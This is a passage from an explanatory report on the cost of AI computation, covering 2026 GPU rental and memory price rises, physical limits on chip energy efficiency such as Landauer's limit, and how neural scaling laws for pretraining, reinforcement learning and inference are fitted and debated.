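Prices kept rising into the autumn. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* includes the increases since January that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published later that month, based on figures from the data company Ornn.

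| Chip | Nebius, per hour, until October 2026 | Nebius, per hour, from October 2026 | Ornn, change since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | +35% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | +160% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $7.15 | $8.50 | +120% |
| B300 (Blackwell) | $7.85 | $9.50 | not given |

Other cloud companies also raised their prices. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, found that between August and October Amazon's rate for H100s reserved and paid for in advance rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour, and Runpod's price rose from $3.29 to $3.99.

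Rental prices have clearly risen, but estimates of the increase vary widely. The data company Silicon Data recorded a rise for the B200 from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, according to UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. Ornn measured a far larger increase of 120% by October, while Nebius's increase was 19%. The trackers probably cover different sellers and lengths of contract.

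Rental prices for the oldest chips fell while those for newer chips rose. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the posted prices of 75 providers. From October 2024 to November 2026, the median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but that group includes both gaming cards and the most expensive data-centre chips, so part of the increase may come from a change in which chips providers offer.

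### Memory became the scarce part

Computers keep the data they are working on in a type of memory called DRAM. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked layers of DRAM next to the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply. The Daily Upside's *From iPads to XBoxes, Device Prices Soar as AI Hoards Memory Chips* explains that they have shifted production from ordinary DRAM to HBM because AI companies pay more.

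The research firm TrendForce found that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025 and expected them to rise another 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ*, 2026). ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张* gives increases of about 80% and 40% for the next two quarters. Compounded, these increases would raise prices about sevenfold in a year.

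Most buyers probably paid less than that. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 4.7-fold, from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion a year later, according to figures in Evertiq and UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Unless manufacturers shipped less memory, the average price can't have risen by more than revenue did. Long-term agreements, which cap the price of nearly half of purchases, help explain the difference.

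Memory was already the largest part of an AI chip's cost before most of these increases. Epoch AI estimates that memory grew from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in August that some of Nvidia's largest customers would in many cases pay over 15% more for servers shipping from early 2027, including those with its newest chip, Vera Rubin. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* puts the cost of a rack of these chips at $7.8 million. Memory makes up 26% of that cost, compared with 9% for a Grace Blackwell rack.

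Home users fared worse than data centres because they pay more for the same hardware. The price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card popular for running AI models locally, rose from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. That cut its performance per dollar by almost half. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, launched at $1,999 and now costs at least $5,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices overall had risen 35% in three months, and The Daily Upside reports that Apple raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by 15% to 25%.

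### How an old chip can get dearer while new chips get better

The performance per dollar of a new chip depends on what engineers can build and what manufacturers charge, while the rent of an old chip depends on what its output is worth and what else the customer could use. Normally a better chip lowers the rent of an older one. The B200 is about 2.25 times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so if anyone could rent a B200 for $8.50 an hour, nobody should pay more than $3.78 an hour for an H100 to do work that suits both equally well.

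Nebius nevertheless charges $4.50 for an H100. Customers may be unable to get enough B200s, or their work may not benefit from the B200's full speed. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips such as the B200 had long waiting times and that some training runs got better value from H100s. Once the newest chips sell out, they no longer limit the price of older ones, and growing demand raises the prices of both.

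Until recently, many observers expected the opposite. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, argued that an old chip becomes worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns, and that rents at the time did not indicate strong demand for used chips. The argument about running costs is correct, but the H100 is far from that point. With its share of the server and cooling, it draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 14 cents an hour at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Even at its low of $1.70 an hour, the rent was 12 times that.

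A customer renting an H100 at $2.35 instead of $1.70 gets 28% less computation per dollar. If better chips raise computation per dollar by 49% a year, they would take about ten months to make up that loss, and about four months to offset the 15% increase in server prices. Somala's data end in 2025, before most of the price increases, and he uses a single price for nearly every chip for as long as it is sold, so his data cannot show how much the shortage reduced the value of new chips in 2026.

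### Scarcity or a break in the trend?

The evidence suggests that prices have risen mainly because of scarcity. If chip technology had stopped improving, old chips would hold their value, but their rents would not rise. Memory has not become several times harder to make either. The Daily Upside reports that Samsung's revenue roughly doubled in the second quarter of 2026 while its net profit rose 14-fold, so customers' payments rose by far more than its costs. The fall in H100 rents between 2023 and 2025 also shows that an earlier shortage ended once supply caught up.

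This shortage could last longer. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that users want grows about tenfold. The comparison is rough because many of those tokens come from small models. Samsung expects the memory shortage to worsen in 2027. Ko reports in *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다* that Nebius expects to sell all of its 2027 capacity, and that the head of the data-centre company Crusoe says A100s and H100s now rent for more than when they were new. Both companies profit from high rents, so they have an interest in making these claims.

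Some signs point the other way. UDN reports that TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise by only 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, partly because computer and phone makers can hardly afford more. Falling AI share prices in the autumn also showed that investors doubt the industry can keep spending at this rate. If it spent less, rents could fall quickly, because the chips already in use would still be there.

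Scarcity may also change the design of chips. According to ITHome, Nvidia is considering cutting the memory stacks on its future Rubin Ultra chip from 12 layers to eight. Each chip would have a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50% more chips. Peak speed per dollar might look unchanged, even though each chip could hold only a smaller model or fewer conversations.

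### From dollars to joules

Even if memory becomes plentiful again, computation cannot become cheaper than the electricity it uses. A dollar buys about 36 million joules at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, so the number of operations a chip can perform per joule limits how many a dollar can buy. Electricity is only about 6% of the cost of renting an H100 at $2.35 an hour, but its share will grow if chip prices fall faster than energy efficiency improves.

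In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011), Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. This pattern, now known as Koomey's law, amounts to about a trillionfold gain over 63 years. Smaller switches need less energy, so the advances that made computers cheaper also made them more efficient.

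Koomey later found that the doubling time at full load had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. At that rate, efficiency rises 14-fold in a decade, compared with 83-fold when it doubles every 1.57 years. Recent AI chips have improved at close to the slower rate. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, while the B200, which followed about two years later, performs about 2.3 × 10¹², or 1.6 times as many.

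Much of the difficulty comes from voltage. Charging a wire takes energy proportional to the square of the voltage, so for decades engineers saved energy by lowering the voltage. But a transistor also has to switch off, and at room temperature the current through an ordinary transistor falls at most tenfold for each 60-millivolt drop in the voltage that controls it. Reducing the current 100,000-fold therefore takes at least 0.3 volts, and chips that run at much lower voltages either leak current or become very slow.

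### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, identified a minimum energy cost for erasing information. A memory cell that holds one unknown bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it forces it into one. This lowers the cell's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, this means that the cell gives off heat of at least

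**E = kT ln 2**

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. One joule could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the principle by holding a tiny bead in a laser trap with two resting places and then forcing it into one of them. The heat given off approached the limit as they slowed the erasure.

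An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, or 240 million times the thermodynamic limit for erasing one bit. This comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because an operation on 16-bit numbers discards many intermediate bits. If it discards 1,000, for example, the gap shrinks to about 240,000-fold.

A practical switch also needs more energy than Landauer's limit to work reliably. The chance that heat flips a switch by accident is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy separating its two states. A chip with 100 billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, performs about 3 × 10²⁷ switching operations a year. To keep the expected number of errors to about one a year, E has to be about 63 kT, or 90 times Landauer's limit. Error correction could allow a smaller margin, but it would also use energy.

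### How far present chips can still improve

Present chip technology will probably reach other limits long before Landauer's. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all of today's chips, could become. It adds up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leakage. Its central estimate is a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. If efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, chips would reach that level after about 20 years, in the early 2040s.

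The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how small wires can become and how many transistors an operation needs. But an error of a factor of four in either direction would move the date by only about five years, because each doubling is short compared with the whole period.

In *Predicting GPU performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expected an earlier end to progress in speed. They assumed that transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. Their model had GPUs levelling off between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations a second, which is 1.5 to 15 times the H100's ordinary 32-bit speed. But the forecast is about the speed of a single GPU. Manufacturers can still join several pieces of silicon in one package, build specialised circuits or use shorter numbers. The H100's AI circuits already perform about 15 times as many operations a second in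 16-bit arithmetic as its ordinary circuits do in 32-bit.

Reducing the energy used to move data may save more than making arithmetic more efficient. Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford University, estimated in 2014 that fetching a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip took more than 100 times as much energy as multiplying it. Placing memory closer to the processor, or on top of it, saves energy by shortening the wires. This is one reason AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though stacked chips are harder to cool.

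These figures give a rough estimate of how long the price of computation could keep falling. An H100 performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar of rent at $2.35 an hour, and about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ per dollar of electricity. If chips and buildings became almost free, the price could fall 17-fold with no gain in efficiency. A 200-fold gain in the efficiency of the chip and everything around it would raise the total to about 3,400-fold. The price would take 20 years to fall that far if computation per dollar grew 49% a year, and 29 years at Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's rate of 33%.

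Chips will never be almost free, so ordinary CMOS is likely to fall short of the full 3,400-fold improvement unless electricity also becomes cheaper. But buyers benefit if progress slows so much that new chips are hardly better than old ones, because a company can then use its chips until they wear out and spread their price over ten years instead of four or five.

### Reversible and other hardware

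Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can work this way. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs the calculation backwards to return its memory to the starting state. This takes extra steps and memory.

Engineers can build something similar with ordinary transistors by charging wires slowly and recovering most of the energy, instead of losing it as heat in every cycle. In an ideal circuit, charging a wire ten times more slowly loses about a tenth as much energy. The start-up Vaire Computing is developing chips of this kind and has spoken of a 4,000-fold gain in efficiency, though not for another 10 to 15 years.

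Such a gain would be worth little at today's prices. If a reversible chip were ten times slower, its owner would need ten times as many chips to do the same work. With electricity at 6% of the total cost, cutting the electricity bill by 90% while multiplying all other costs by ten would make computation more than nine times as expensive. Reversible computing makes sense only if chips become very cheap, or where power and cooling are so scarce that extra chips are easier to buy.

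Cooling a computer does not lower Landauer's limit once the energy used for refrigeration is counted. At 4 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is 1/75 of what it is at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, which cancels the gain exactly. Superconducting circuits, which carry current without resistance at such temperatures, could still use less energy than CMOS, because CMOS is so far above the limit. To do so, they would have to save more energy than their refrigerators use, and real refrigerators are much less efficient than a perfect one.

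Analogue chips reduce the need to move data by storing a model's parameters as electrical resistances and doing the multiplication in the same place. The current through a resistance is proportional to the voltage across it, and currents that flow into one wire add up, so a grid of resistances can perform thousands of multiplications and additions at once. The results contain noise, and converting them to digital form takes energy. The approach therefore suits running finished models, which often tolerate imprecise numbers, better than training them, because the parameters change constantly during training and small errors can build up.

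## What do neural scaling laws say?

AI developers spend the savings from cheaper computation on larger training runs, because a model trained with more computation predicts text better and they can estimate in advance by how much. They make these estimates with neural scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, to its number of parameters, the amount of text it learns from or the computation used to train it.

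### How researchers make a scaling law

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it has to choose the model's size and settings without trying them first. Researchers therefore train many small models, record the loss of each, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they want to build. The curve is usually a power law, y = kx^(−b), in which every tenfold increase in x multiplies y by the same factor. It appears as a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes.

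Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu wrote the first broad study of this kind, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They found that in image recognition, language and speech, error fell as a power law of the amount of training data. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues objected in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) that knowing such a law exists is not enough for a developer to predict how well a particular model will do. They fitted a formula that included model size as well as data.

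Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI studied language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Loss followed power laws in parameters, data and compute, and doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The model's shape mattered much less. Changing the ratio of width to depth 40-fold affected the loss only slightly, so developers could expect a better model simply from enlarging a familiar design.

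Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. In one of their three methods, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text, and the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. They fitted a power law to the best size at each budget and extended it to 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets and the amount DeepMind had already used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters.

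The analysis put the best size for a model trained with Gopher's compute at only 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on more than four times as much text as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. This is good evidence for the method because the prediction came before the result, though the test compared only two large models.

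### The formula for loss

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their results:

**L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and tokens. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on too few tokens.

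Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered that the published constants were wrong. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, and the published formula did not fit them. Its margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original authors confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

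**L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366**

For Gopher, this gives a penalty of 0.05 for parameters and 0.13 for data, so the model was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on. For Chinchilla, which used almost the same compute, both penalties are about 0.08, and their sum is 0.16 compared with Gopher's 0.18.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so the best N and D for any budget C follow from the formula, and substituting them leaves an equation in compute alone. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version based on the original constants:

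**L = 1.7 + 1070 C^(−0.155)**

The second term is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. It is about 0.20 at 10²⁴ FLOP, 0.14 at 10²⁵ and 0.10 at 10²⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70, cutting it by 30%. Halving it takes about 87 times as much compute.

Pearce and Song (2024) calculate in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that the corrected constants give an exponent of 0.178, so each tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the reducible loss. But the corrected irreducible loss is also higher, which leaves only about 0.14 of reducible loss at 10²⁴ FLOP and 0.06 at 10²⁶. Two fits to the same experiments therefore differ by about a third on how much improvement is still possible. Nobody can measure the irreducible loss directly, so estimates of it depend on the shape of the fitted curve.

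### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The two teams disagreed about how to divide additional compute between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with compute (C) as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that both grow roughly as C^0.5. With 1,000 times as much compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would train a model about 155 times as large on 6.5 times as much text, while one following Hoffmann's would increase both about 32 times. Kaplan's rule influenced the design of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models, which were therefore too large for the amount of compute used to train them.

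Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the discrepancy came from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it during training, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's approach and then corrected it step by step.

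| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's approach | 0.84 |
| Counting the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate on a schedule suited to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size instead, with no such schedule | 0.50 |

The first figure is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88 before adjusting it. The schedule made little difference. Leaving out the last layer understated the computation by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, when the learning rate rises, was so long that some small models should have finished training before it ended.

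Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They took Hoffmann's formula, left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and considered only models in Kaplan's size range. The formula then produced exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Measured this way, the relationship is curved, and Kaplan's team had extended a straight line from its lower end. A close fit did not rule out this error, since a straight line explained 99.9% of the variation in Porian's reproduction of the mistaken law.

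Hoffmann's rule works out at about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers now often train them on far more text than the rule suggests.

Meta, for example, trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. That took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than Chinchilla. By the corrected formula, such a model would have a loss about 0.05 higher than Chinchilla's. But at two operations per parameter for each token, generating 10 trillion tokens would take it 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 1.4 × 10²⁴ for Chinchilla. Including training, the smaller model would need less than half as much computation, and it would fit on a much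 smaller computer.

### From loss to test scores

To forecast capabilities, researchers add a second step that converts loss into a test score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual formula:

**score ≈ a · σ(b(L − l₀)) + c**

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a, b, c and l₀ are constants fitted for each test. The score, plotted against the logarithm of compute, stays near the level of random guessing, then climbs, then levels off. The same reduction in loss can therefore add 20 points to one test score and nothing to another.

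Performance rises more steeply on tasks with many steps. Gundlach and colleagues model success on a task with p steps as the score for one step raised to the power p. If a model improves from 80% to 90% on each step, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 11% to 35%.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted S-curves to the high end of scores at each level of pretraining compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six tests, curves based on earlier models remained accurate for later ones. In mathematics, however, the scores developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute kept rising, so a curve fitted in one year was too low for the next.

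Performance on single tasks is harder to predict than average performance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, but levels off or gets worse on others. Across 66 tasks, S-curves had an average error of 3.6%, compared with 2.0% for a neural network trained on the histories of earlier models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds more promise in simple formulas, which can predict accuracy on several popular tests directly from training compute, without first predicting loss.

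Small models score close to zero on the most difficult tests, which leaves no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Hinted Scaling Laws* by giving the models help, such as part of a worked solution. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, so the researchers could fit one S-curve relating scores to both help and compute, then set the help to zero to predict unaided scores.

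Researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict how a model trained with 10²³ FLOP would score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The forecast that used hints was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. An ability that seems to appear abruptly may therefore have been improving gradually, at levels too low for the test to detect.

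### Reinforcement learning

These formulas describe pretraining, but developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful approaches more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a comparable law. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-curve:

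**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]**

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

The ceiling depended on the training method. For example, using more precise numbers in the last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at larger ones. More compute only brings a model closer to the ceiling of its current method, so it can be a poor substitute for a better method.

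It is also unclear how far these curves extend. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Khatri's S-curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which scores rise by the same amount for every tenfold increase in compute. Both fitted the data almost equally well. When the researchers continued training to nearly twice the original compute, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, but one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and less so for coding and planning.

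Meta has reported steady gains of the second kind for Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026, but they could also be the middle of an S-curve. Predicting results at twice the compute is a much weaker test than Hoffmann's 190-fold extrapolation. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute for reinforcement learning too, but notes that few such studies exist. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) says earlier work did not establish how the amount of pretraining changes the curve. A developer would need to know this to divide a budget between the two stages.

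### More attempts and longer reasoning

A trained model can use extra compute to make several attempts at a problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Gains over a whole test are slower because some problems are much harder than others. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) cites a formula for the share of problems solved in k attempts, log(share) = ak^(−b), where a is negative. The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so it is most useful where a computer can check the answers, as with formal proofs.

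Extra attempts can partly replace a larger model. Sengupta and colleagues describe research in which a small model using a search procedure was sometimes more cost-effective than a large model answering directly. The best model size still grew about sevenfold for each tenfold increase in inference compute. The gains from extra attempts also overlap with those from reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often made a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt but reduced the share of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts. Both figures rose, however, on one planning task with a very low initial success rate.

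There is less public evidence on the effect of letting a model reason for longer before it answers. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it published a chart in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the compute used per answer. The chart had no figures for that compute, so outsiders could not derive a formula from it.

### From a curve to a data centre

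Scaling laws let a developer present a larger training run as an investment with a partly predictable return. In April 2026 Meta wrote that it tracks how Muse Spark improves with pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning at the time of use. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta regards the model as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which each generation must validate the previous one before Meta trains a larger model.

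The compute formula shows why such a ladder leads to data centres. The following estimates assume a 100-day training run on H100 chips working at 40% of their peak speed, with the same power draw (1.4 kilowatts) and rent ($2.35 an hour) as before.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | H100s | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.20 | 290 | 0.4 MW | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.14 | 2,900 | 4 MW | $16 million |
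| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.10 | 29,000 | 40 MW | $160 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.07 | 290,000 | 400 MW | $1.6 billion |

The last step costs over $1.4 billion and lowers the loss by 0.03. The formula cannot show whether that is worth the money, because it does not convert loss into useful abilities or revenue. The case for spending the money depends on what earlier reductions in loss achieved. On OpenAI's own measure, for instance, the loss fell by only 0.15 between GPT-4 and the later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics, although step-by-step reasoning also contributed to that result.

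The curves for inference give companies a second reason to build computing capacity, since offering more attempts or longer reasoning takes more chips per customer. But location is not a variable in any of these formulas. The argument for putting 290,000 chips on one site is an engineering one, since chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results.

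## Are scaling laws facts of nature or of particular models and data?

Using a scaling law to justify a new data centre means assuming that the law will hold for models larger than any yet trained. That would be safe if scaling laws were facts of nature, but it is riskier if they only summarise how today's models learn from today's text. The evidence suggests that they are somewhere in between. Error falls as a power law in so many settings that there is probably a general reason for it. But the exponent, which sets how fast error falls, varies between tasks and sometimes between models trained on the same task.

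### What physical laws have that fitted curves lack

There is good reason to call a regularity a physical law if scientists can derive it from something more basic, if its constants hold across different systems, and if they know the conditions under which it applies. Landauer's limit meets all three criteria. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics, its only physical constant is Boltzmann's, and it applies to any device that erases information at a given temperature.

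Engineers derive some scaling rules from theory and only fit others to past experience. Open Forum's *Will bigger always mean better?*, an article by the applied mathematician Nathan Garland, gives wind tunnels as an example of the first kind. A theorem about physical units shows that air flows around a small model aircraft just as it does around a full-sized one if certain ratios match. At low speeds the most important ratio is density × speed × length ÷ viscosity, so a model one-tenth the size needs air that is ten times as dense or moves ten times as fast. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge instead extrapolated from smaller bridges. Four months after the bridge opened in 1940, a moderate wind set off an instability that their rules did not cover, and the deck tore itself apart. Garland thinks the scaling laws of language models are more like Moore's law, a fitted line that guided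 chipmakers for decades before transistors became so small that they leaked current.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, also calls scaling laws "empirical generalisations, not laws of physics". He contrasts this with the confidence of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Altman added that the scaling laws were accurate over many orders of magnitude. MacKenzie takes the laws seriously but points out that a logarithm implies diminishing returns.

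Hoffmann's formula for loss has five constants that researchers have to fit to experiments, and nobody knows how far it extends. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes scaling laws as simple empirical laws that hold within a family of architectures, and treats the origin of the exponent as an open question. An empirical law with a limited range need not be an accident. A spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, although engineers have to measure each spring's stiffness and the rule fails if they pull too hard. Physicists trust the rule because they can explain it by the forces between atoms. Scaling laws would deserve similar trust if researchers could explain them and say where they stop holding.

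A claim also has to be testable. The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak hypothesis, that loss falls as a power of compute, from a strong one, that new abilities emerge unpredictably as loss falls. The weak hypothesis is easy to test, because the loss could stop falling, but it matters only if a lower loss brings new abilities. They consider the strong hypothesis unfalsifiable because its supporters do not say which abilities will appear or when. Van Adrichem and colleagues have since made part of it testable. They predicted the test score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute by giving hints to small models. This method works only for abilities that already have a test, which excludes any that nobody has thought of.

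### Different exponents for the same task

Hestness and colleagues' early survey found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 in different fields, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note. Ten times as much training data therefore cuts the error by between 15% and 55%, depending on the field. No single exponent applies to all learning, but each task could still have a single exponent. Many researchers believe that all sufficiently powerful architectures share the same exponent on a given task and differ only by a constant factor.

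The strongest evidence against this view comes from chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) compared four network architectures trained on the same data, up to 34 million examples, to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. If the molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, while other architectures have it built in to varying degrees.

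| Architecture | How it handles rotation | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | learns it from examples | 0.142 | 132 times as much |
| MC-EGNN | built in, using simple vectors | 0.173 | 55 times as much |
| GemNet-OC | built in, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times as much |
| eSEN | built in, using more detailed geometry | 0.403 | 6 times as much |

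The exponents differ almost threefold, far more than the fitting errors. Adding a training penalty for breaking the symmetry did not improve the ordinary network's exponent for compute, so the benefit seems to come from the architecture. However, each model in the study was small enough to fit on a single GPU, and text has no known symmetry as exact as rotation. The result shows that an architecture can change the exponent, but not that anyone will find one that does so for language.

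Researchers have found similar effects elsewhere, mostly on a small scale. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) describes a particle physics study in which six classifiers had exponents from 0.037 to 0.105 on the same task. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025), the exponent improved with a network's depth but hardly changed beyond three layers. This may explain why large modern networks look so alike, since most are well past the depth at which adding layers changes the exponent.

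The training procedure may matter too. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, varied the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters, in a simplified mathematical model of learning. The scaling exponent was about 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with a more sophisticated method. They leave open whether this carries over to large language models. An early sign that it may not is that the optimiser Muon, which some developers now use in place of the older Adam, seems to speed up language-model training by a constant factor without changing the exponent much.

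Even the form of the equation is unsettled. *ArchSpace* (2026) finds that a formula in which model size and data interact fits measured losses better than one like Hoffmann's, which adds a separate penalty for each. The interaction's exponent was 0.51 for one family of models and 0.40 for another.

### Choosing better data

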